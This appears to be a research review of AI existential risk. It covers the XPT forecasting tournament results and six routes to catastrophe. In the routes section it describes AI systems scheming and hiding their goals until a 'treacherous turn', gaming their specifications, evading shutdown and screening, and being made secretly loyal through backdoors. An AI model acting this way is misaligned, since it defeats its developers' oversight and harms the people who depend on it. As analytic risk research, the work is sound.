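Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, and later debated the questions in teams. Each team combined its reasons into a shared document, with arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and members could revise their own forecasts as they went.

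Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback is slow. The XPT therefore also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. For questions beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts.

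The people with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates of risk. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting others' answers were also better at predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

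The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts to 2100:

| Threat | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
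| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

In the first four rows, "experts" means specialists in that threat, with about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only seven for pathogens. The last row covers experts of all kinds. The organizers asked about pathogens in a separate survey without discussion because they worried that a debate might produce dangerous ideas. For non-anthropogenic events, such as asteroid impacts, superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 0.05% and of extinction at 0.0043%.

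### A tenth of humanity or nearly all of it

The threat that superforecasters ranked highest depends on the number of deaths. They thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that they expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes and 2% of nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction.

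Some of the reasons are geographical. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, forecasters say that a war between great powers would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest and leave people on isolated islands or in the Arctic outside the target areas. A nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail, could still reach them, but participants disagreed widely about how severe it would be. This disagreement may explain why the estimates of superforecasters and nuclear experts differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and a factor of seven for extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI may be different because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

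Experts rank AI first for both catastrophe and extinction. They rank nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens for catastrophe but below them for extinction. This reversal could easily be an accident of who answered, since the nuclear estimates come from nuclear experts and the pathogen estimates from seven biorisk experts. Williams reports that each group as a whole considered biological threats the least likely of the three human-caused dangers.

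AI's share of the total risk also differs between the two groups. Dividing AI's figure by the total gives it 24% of catastrophic risk and 38% of extinction risk among superforecasters, and 60% and 50% among experts. But these shares depend heavily on which total is used. The superforecasters' extinction figures for individual threats add up to only 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for any cause. Dividing by that sum instead raises AI's share from 38% to 81%. Part of the gap may be risk from threats the tournament did not name, and part may arise because medians for separate questions need not add up to the median for the total.

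Superforecasters disagree with Ord about the size of the threats and about some of the ratios between them, although Hadshar says they agree about the ratios. The two give roughly the same ratio between nuclear war and natural hazards, but Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times above that from nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it only five times above. Ord also considers engineered pandemics about 33 times more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times more likely than engineered pandemics to cause extinction. Ord's broader definition of existential risk doesn't seem to explain this reversal, because it includes a collapse without recovery, which a nuclear war might well cause.

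The tournament's definitions also leave out permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who thinks it is likely would attribute a larger share of existential risk to AI than the extinction figures show.

Where money should go also depends on more than the size of each threat. The organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. They may have thought that preventing nuclear war deserved more money overall but that AI safety was more underfunded.

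### Why the two sides did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They argue that this would be surprising if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, knowing that nobody would soon prove them wrong about 2100. In support, they found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. Those people also overestimated how worried the others were.

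The debate may have lacked expertise and focus. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten. The discussion was spread over 59 questions, and he would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. Many other superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype.

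The expert sample was not neutral either. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The effective altruism movement takes existential risk very seriously. One reader adds that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about catastrophe.

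The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general, which evidence about AI alone would not settle.

To look for the roots of the dispute, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), a podcast interview, the institute's research director Ezra Karger describes four possible explanations:

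- The two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments.
- They had different expectations for the next few years.
- They had different expectations for the more distant future.
- They disagreed about how the world works in general.

Karger rejects the first explanation because participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly understood one another by the end. The second explanation also found little support. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and said how each answer would change their minds. Answering the best of these questions would be expected to narrow the initial gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point. Karger thinks the evidence supports the last two explanations.

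One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The skeptics said this finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, so they did not expect to change their minds.

Both groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the skeptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. Rodriguez takes this to mean that the skeptics mainly expect the danger to arrive later.

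Timing is probably an important part of it, but the thousand-year question also counted cases where AI causes the population to fall by half and human wellbeing to drop sharply, so some of the jump from 0.1% to 30% may come from this wider definition. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 3.5% per century, still far more than the skeptics gave for the years to 2100.

Forecasters can converge when the evidence is more concrete. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after superforecasters and experts saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's predictions. No trial can provide the same kind of evidence about an AI takeover in 2080.

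### What the early results imply for 2100

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved:

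| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' view of how fast AI improves by about 65 to 1. But the same general advance in language models led to all four, so the evidence favors the experts' view much less strongly than that.

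Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both greatly overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

The superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI, but they were not necessarily as wrong about its danger. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate was still only a sixth of the experts', so most of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists. Scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

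The institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, so the results give no reason to prefer one group's estimates for 2100.

It may also have tested the wrong skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts no catastrophe would look accurate every year until one happened.

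Forecasts elsewhere rose after the tournament. Astral Codex Ten reports that between summer 2022 and summer 2023, the estimated chance of a global catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 30% to 38%, and that of a catastrophe from AI rose from 6% to 15%, so AI's share of the total roughly doubled, from 20% to 39%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during that year. But when the institute asked a few of its own forecasters again in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

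### AI as a cause and as an amplifier

These comparisons treat AI as one threat beside the others, although AI can also make the others more likely. Ord explains how this could happen with pandemics. Very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but the chance that at least one of them can do it grows as more people acquire the skill. Suppose one person in a million would release one if able. Among 10,000 people with the skill, the expected number of willing attackers is 0.01. If AI gives the same skill to a million people, the expected number rises to 1.

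An attacker would still need materials and some luck. Even so, the median biosecurity expert in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* expected the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill.

AI and war could each affect the risk from the other. Participants in the XPT listed the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk among their open questions. The concerned group in the later study said a major war would sharply raise their estimate of AI risk. Karger suggests that they may expect governments at war to spend heavily on AI, which could also increase the danger from biological weapons. AI could also reduce some risks, for example by speeding up vaccine research, so its net effect on the other risks in the table is uncertain.

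Because AI can amplify other risks, it is easy to count the same risk twice. Suppose unaligned AI carries a 10% risk and engineered pandemics carry 3%, but two of those three percentage points exist only because AI has made pathogens easier to design. If we ignore the small chance of both disasters, the total is 13%. A study of AI could reasonably attribute 12 points to AI, while a study of pandemics could attribute 3 to pandemics. Adding these figures gives 15%, because both include the same two points.

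Both studies' figures are correct. Removing AI would lower the total by 12 points, and perfect defenses against pathogens would lower it by 3. Putting the points shared by both threats in only one row avoids counting them twice, but it understates how much a measure against the other threat could reduce the total.

Ord avoids some double counting by limiting the AI row of his table to unaligned systems, so a pandemic that a terrorist engineers with help from an obedient chatbot counts as an engineered pandemic. The AI row therefore understates AI's part in the total. If half of the risk he assigns to engineered pandemics depended on help from AI, AI would be involved in about 70% of existential risk, rather than 60%.

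The boundaries between the XPT's risk categories are less clear. Williams found that biorisk experts gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for mass death from engineered pathogens, but fairly similar ones for laboratory escapes and attacks by states or terrorists. She suggests that the experts may have had another route in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen itself. Such an event could count towards both the AI and engineered-pathogen rows of the tournament's results, and nobody can tell from the published medians how much it contributes to either.

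## By what routes could AI cause an existential catastrophe?

Researchers have described at least six routes by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so a single probability for AI covers several very different scenarios. In some, AI systems take power away from people. In others, people use obedient AI against one another, or competition produces an outcome that nobody wanted. Each route depends on assumptions that the others don't all share, so evidence against one may not affect the rest, or may even make another more likely.

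### One superintelligence takes over

The conventional account of AI catastrophe combines two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a trivial or harmful one. Instrumental convergence means that the system would have reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources whatever its goal is. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates both with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips.

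These ideas show at most that such a system is possible. To get from there to a catastrophe, a longer chain of events has to happen:

1. AI begins to do much of the research that improves AI, and progress speeds up sharply.
2. One system pulls far ahead of humans and of all other AI.
3. Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and it hides the difference.
4. It gains control of computers, then of money, factories and power supplies, and each gain makes the next one easier.
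5. Humans can no longer stop it, and it kills or permanently disempowers them.

The third step involves scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that seemed aligned in training becomes capable enough to reveal other priorities. The fourth step makes this route so hard to stop once it is under way. Kasirzadeh contrasts it with nature, where predators that eat too much of their prey go hungry. Nothing similar limits a system that gets better at acquiring computers with each one it acquires. AI could even end humanity as a side effect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning that very powerful AIs in need of energy could take over the electric grid, and civilization would break down without it.

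The risk depends a lot on how fast AI improves. Suppose governments need a year to notice a dangerous system and agree on a response. If AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year. If it doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold, and a system that experts could have contained in January may be far too capable for them to contain by December.

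The most serious objection is that no system will get so far ahead unnoticed. Several companies have models of similar strength, and a weak misaligned system should try a small takeover and fail before any system can succeed at a large one. The objection depends on warnings like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

The usual reply is that a scheming system would avoid giving such warnings, because it gains nothing by acting before it can win. Rival systems would help only if they didn't share its flaw and had some reason to side with humans. This seems right about a patient schemer, but developers would have to produce one without first producing many that act too early. The objection therefore makes this route less likely if progress is gradual, but it is much weaker if AI research speeds itself up within months.

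### Many systems slip out of human control

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a route to catastrophe in which no single AI system dominates. He tells two stories, which he calls going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang".

The whimper begins because developers can most easily train AI to do things they can measure. For example, a police department can train a system to reduce reported crime far more easily than one to keep people safe, and the system may learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming, where a system does what its instructions literally require but defeats their purpose. At first people notice and improve the measure. But the systems also get better at producing good figures, and people come to rely on other AI systems to check whether those figures are accurate.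 Profits, safety statistics and reported satisfaction all look excellent, while people gradually lose the ability to find out what is going on or to change it.

The sudden catastrophe begins in training. A system that seeks influence for its own sake has an incentive to perform well, because developers will then deploy it. Developers who screen for such systems catch only the obvious ones, so the subtle ones spread through companies, governments and armies. They behave well as long as that helps them gain or keep influence. Then a war or natural disaster disrupts several of them at once. The failures spread from one system to the next, and by then people depend too heavily on the systems to shut them down.

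Both stories assume that what people care about will remain harder to measure than the available substitutes, and that anyone who waits for better measures will lose out to competitors. The bang story also requires many systems to fail at the same time.

Critics object that neither story ends in an existential catastrophe. If each AI were strong enough to take over alone, one of them would probably have done so already, so the stories must concern systems that are each weak and run only a small part of the world. These systems have different owners and goals, and companies introduce them years apart. When one does damage, its victims sue, governments regulate, and the next version is better. Even if many of them failed together, some isolated peoples in the Amazon would survive because they barely depend on the outside world. Civilization could also recover, as Europe did within roughly a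 thousand years of the fall of Rome. Failing systems could not sustain a permanent dystopia either, because that requires systems that work well together.

One reply is that extinction doesn't require a plan. Humans have wiped out many species by changing their habitats for other purposes, and competing AI systems could do the same to humans. Lawsuits and public outcry protect people only while courts and the media still answer to them. The systems may also have more in common than the critics assume. Suppose ten essential systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they are copies of one model sharing a hidden flaw, that chance could be as high as 1%.

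The objection is stronger against the bang than against the whimper, because a sudden breakdown would leave survivors who might rebuild. In the whimper, people can no longer correct the systems that run their world. If that situation lasts, it is already an existential catastrophe under the wider definition.

### People use AI to build weapons of mass death

Misuse needs less from AI than either kind of takeover because people supply the goal and much of the planning, so it could become dangerous earlier. Chin models it as a short, direct chain in which an AI model has the knowledge to help with biological or other weapons, somebody releases such a weapon, and very many people die. For example, a group gets past a model's safeguards or finds a model without any. The model helps the group design a pathogen, obtain materials and solve laboratory problems. The group then releases the pathogen,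 which spreads faster than health authorities can respond.

As evidence that AI lowers the barriers, Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that machine learning for drug discovery could also be used to design toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. The study supports the claim that AI can help design a weapon, but not that the weapon could kill billions, because nerve agents don't spread from person to person and somebody still has to make the compound. Chin noted in September 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown ways to make biological weapons.

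The main objection to treating misuse as an existential risk is the large gap between mass death and extinction. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery. They give the example of the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. With a world population of 8 billion, even much deadlier events would leave many survivors:

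| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 billion |
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

The last row is roughly the threshold that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used for extinction. Reaching it would take more than a slightly stronger version of the same weapon. As people die or isolate themselves, a virus has fewer hosts to infect. Some people may have natural resistance, and others live on remote islands or at research stations. Killing the last million people could easily be harder than killing the first seven billion. Few groups would want to kill everyone, since most violent movements hope that their own side will survive.

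There are two main replies. First, an attacker could release several pathogens with long incubation periods, so that they reached remote places before anyone knew to isolate. Second, the disease would not have to kill everyone, because the loss of farmers, engineers and doctors would cause further deaths, and the survivors might never rebuild. Grey and Segerie cite earlier work that found such an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable.

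For a weapon that leaves survivors, the risk is a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(mass death) × P(no recovery | mass death)

If mass death has a probability of 5% and the survivors fail to recover in one case out of fifty, the resulting existential risk is 0.1%. Two analysts can therefore agree on how likely terrorists using chatbots are to cause mass death and still differ by a factor of ten on existential risk, because they disagree about how likely survivors are to recover.

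### A small group seizes power

AI that reliably obeys its owners creates a different danger, which is that a few people could use it to seize power. Someone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 50 people and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or warning others, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 59%.

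In one scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted, unsupervised access to their company's newest internal AI system and begin to use it to gain power for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a group could also make AI systems secretly loyal to it. These systems would appear to respect the law while working for the group, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recounts. Developers could derive an entire AI workforce from a few compromised systems, so a single hidden instruction might spread through many offices and companies.

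This is most worrying in the armed forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to capture an automated military, including backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyberattacks. After the coup, the same technology could keep the new rulers in power. Dictators today have to keep enough people satisfied to carry out orders and run the state, but a dictator who could use AI for this work could ignore nearly everyone.

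This route assumes that alignment works well enough for the plotters to trust their own systems, that a few people control much stronger AI than everyone else, and that governments hand over administration and the use of force to AI before they have good ways to detect hidden loyalties in it.

Even if all this happened, it might be in only one country. Other states would still have their own armies and AI, and past dictatorships have all ended. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a coup would be an existential catastrophe.

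The reply depends on economic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers two groups on the same growth curve, with one further along it. If both economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, the leader's relative advantage never changes. But AI might make growth faster as the economy gets larger. A simple curve of this kind is:

output at time t = 1 / (T − t)

where T is the date at which output would become infinite. Suppose the leader is ten years from its T and the follower is eleven years from its own. The leader's economy is 1.1 times as large. Nine years later, the leader is one year away and the follower two, so the ratio is 2. When the leader is one month away, the ratio is 13. Real economies run into physical limits, so the ratio would stop rising at some point, perhaps too early to matter. If it didn't, a group that had seized one leading country might come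 to dominate the rest without a war. Its rivals could also do this calculation, and they might not wait.

### People lose influence without a seizure of power

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no person or AI system set out to take it. Its argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture has always relied on humans to create it and pass it on. As AI becomes better and cheaper in all of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people.

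The losses can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation lobby for laws that speed it up. AI-generated media make handing more control to AI seem sensible. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore voters who object. Each decision can look reasonable, because a company or country that keeps people in charge risks losing out to one that doesn't. Eventually, people may be unable to get even the resources they need to live.

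*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts part of this argument, including a point about culture. Until now, ideas that made people unproductive or got them killed tended to die out with the societies that held them. If AI does the work, such ideas could spread without that limit. But the essay argues that the convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in control rather than none.

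When wages disappear, income goes to the humans who own the machines. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax the proceeds. People with money also decide which cultural products succeed. Most importantly, perhaps a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them can ask an honest, superintelligent adviser whether current policy will cost them their power, and they are few enough to make a deal with each other. The essay's guess is that everyone being disempowered despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

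Defenders reply that people can keep formal ownership while losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has no say in how the government spends it. Property rights depend on the state, and a person without a wage has nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing them. Culture also shapes what consumers want, so their demand is a weak check on it. AI that works for an institution may serve the institution's interests over those of the person nominally in charge.

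The example of the English kings supports the defenders less than it seems to. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and his successors faced the threat of further revolts. The kings' loss of power therefore looks more like a takeover followed by surrender than a quiet drift.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a stronger version of the argument, in which AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. About 20 leading companies compete for customers. People prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and they come to believe that AI deserves a growing share of resources. Those who resist fall behind economically. This seems the most plausible form of the route, because it explains why people with access to honest advice might not want it. But it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years. According to the essay,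 this is doubtful because people would have set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and these systems would either improve it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide towards disaster without fighting back. The feedback loops in their accounts only make matters worse, whereas new technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects similar opposition to AI, possibly from skilled professionals who are better able to organize.

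He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit et al. expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to contain any revolt. Resistance would have to come while governments still relied on human police and soldiers. It would then make gradual disempowerment less likely but violent conflict more likely.

### Competition leads to war or collapse

Fear of superhuman AI could cause a disaster before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect superhuman AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He also imagines a conflict within a country between "AI loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to AI.

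Between states, the danger is a preventive war. Suppose a government gives its rival a probability p of gaining permanent dominance through AI. It thinks that living under this dominance would cost L and that a war to prevent it would cost W. War looks worthwhile if:

p × L > W

If L is 100 and W is 30, the government attacks once it believes p is above 30%, and that belief may be quite wrong. Rivals could calm each other by proving that they had slowed down, but computing centers and software are hard to inspect, and a promise nobody can check does little to lower p. A resulting war could involve nuclear weapons, or lead both sides to give AI control of weapons before testing it properly.

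Kasirzadeh describes a less direct path in her "perfect storm" scenario, set in 2035. AI has filled the media with convincing fakes, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centered blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people distrust official instructions, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Countries facing crises at home cannot organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

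Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one region quickly reaches all the others, as COVID-19 showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic reached almost every country, and the economies it disrupted recovered. Like misuse, this route needs a separate argument that the survivors would not rebuild, and Kasirzadeh says only that they might not. Competition may matter more because it makes the other routes more likely, by shortening tests and concentrating power.

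### How different taxonomies sort the same routes

Three well-known schemes divide these routes differently. Hendrycks and colleagues sort them by the source of the danger. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort them mainly by who, if anyone, intends the harm, and Kasirzadeh sorts them by how the damage builds up.

Kasirzadeh calls a risk "decisive" if it consists of an abrupt, large-scale event that superintelligence causes, and "accumulative" if smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. In decisive scenarios, one system that can reach every important part of the world causes the disturbance. In accumulative scenarios, many systems each damage a few sectors, and the damage compounds. She points out that the distinction also challenges some definitions of existential catastrophe, such as Ord's, which counts only a single decisive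 event and not a series of lesser harms that add up to a disaster.

The six routes fit the three schemes roughly as follows:

| Route | Hendrycks and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence takes over | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Decisive |
| Many systems slip out of control | Rogue AIs | Misalignment or structural risk | Mostly accumulative |
| Weapons of mass death | Malicious use | Misuse | Unclear |
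| A small group seizes power | Malicious use | Misuse, if the group are users | Unclear |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI races | Structural risk | Accumulative, but without a trigger |
| War or collapse | AI races | Structural risk | Accumulative |

Several of these placements are debatable. A pandemic that terrorists start with a chatbot's help is abrupt, but it isn't decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense because superintelligence doesn't cause it. A coup by the leaders of an AI company may not fit Google DeepMind's misuse category, because the adversary in that category is the user and these leaders are the developers. Gradual disempowerment builds up slowly, but it can become permanent without a collapse.

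The perfect storm is even harder to classify. Suppose a criminal gang orders the cyberattack, using an AI it could get only because competing companies had rushed its release. Kasirzadeh counts the whole sequence as accumulative. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, the attack is misuse and the wars that follow are a structural risk. The scenario fits at least three of Hendrycks and colleagues' categories, because the gang is malicious, the companies were racing and their security was poor. Grey and Segerie, who divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, treat racing as an "amplifier" that makes every category more likely, not as a category of its own. In Chin's list, the scenario begins as cyber offense and ends as geopolitical risk.

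These differences carry over to the shares. Imagine that a researcher expects a hundred catastrophic futures to consist of the following:

- 40 sudden takeovers by one superintelligence
- 20 pandemics that terrorists engineer with AI
- 20 perfect storms that begin with a criminal cyberattack
- 20 cases of gradual disempowerment

If she uses Google DeepMind's scheme and sorts the perfect storms by the attack that set them off, she will report 40% for misuse. If she uses Kasirzadeh's scheme, she will report 40% for accumulative risk. The two categories are the same size, but they share only the 20 perfect storms. If she kept Google DeepMind's scheme but sorted the storms by the wars they end in, misuse would fall to 20%. Two published shares may therefore differ only because the researchers sorted their scenarios differently.

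Converting risk shares from one scheme to another requires the underlying scenarios, which are rarely published with the shares. Chin suggests describing each risk by several features in addition to its category, including whether someone intends the harm, whether humans or AI cause it, whether one system or many are involved, and whether the path to disaster is direct or runs through feedback loops. Analysts could then re-sort each other's scenarios, though they could still disagree about how probable each one is.

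### The unfinished review of threat models

The systematic review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute could eventually provide a common list of scenarios. In May 2026 it was still at its first stage and had not published any findings. The team had preregistered its methods, was collecting documents, and had invited experts to suggest ones it had missed. To qualify, a document must develop a threat model with causal mechanisms, or a way of classifying such models. The team excludes work that proposes solutions to a threat while taking the threat for granted. Later papers are supposed to identify gaps and disagreements and work towards a consensus among researchers.

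Bareis, Ackerl and Heil have completed a different review, of the background assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found a fragmented debate with bold claims that often lacked support, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of catastrophe. This criticism is fair, particularly for the first route, which relies heavily on accelerating growth. But they drew their papers from two academic databases, and much of the most detailed argument about threat models has appeared elsewhere. Christiano's essay was a forum post, as were the main objections to it and the replies. The unfinished review also draws on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and includes blog posts and book chapters, so it should cover more of these arguments, though many of them will not have been peer reviewed.

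## Which AI threat models do researchers think most likely?

No narrow scenario stands out as the most likely. When AI safety researchers divided the risk from AI among five scenarios in 2020, the median share for each was about a tenth. Misaligned AI ranks first if several of those scenarios are counted as one. Some people have since published breakdowns in which misaligned AI makes up less than half of the risk, while others still consider it the main danger.

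### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. Most worked at organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the one that happened:

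- Superintelligence: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking: Christiano's "bang", in which many influence-seeking AIs fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Easy-to-measure goals: Christiano's "whimper", in which humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe.
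- Misuse: one or more actors cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, outside such a war.
- Other scenarios.

The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they included under "other", most of which had never appeared in public. An even split would give each of the six options about 17%, so the group as a whole came close to having no favorite.

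Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the survey's unpublished full results, calls this surprising. People could use AI to start a war or design a weapon before anyone builds a superintelligence, so one might expect those scenarios to rank higher. One possible explanation is that the survivors of an early war or attack might rebuild.

In the full results, respondents' median estimate of the total risk of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents tended to worry slightly more about the threats closest to their own work. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical research worried more about systems that optimize for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly the size of the gap between 10% and 15%, so a sample with more policy researchers might have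 produced a slightly different ranking.

### Why similar medians can hide strong opinions

Individual answers were much less even across scenarios than the medians. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20%, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. Nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, which leaves at least 70% for the rest.

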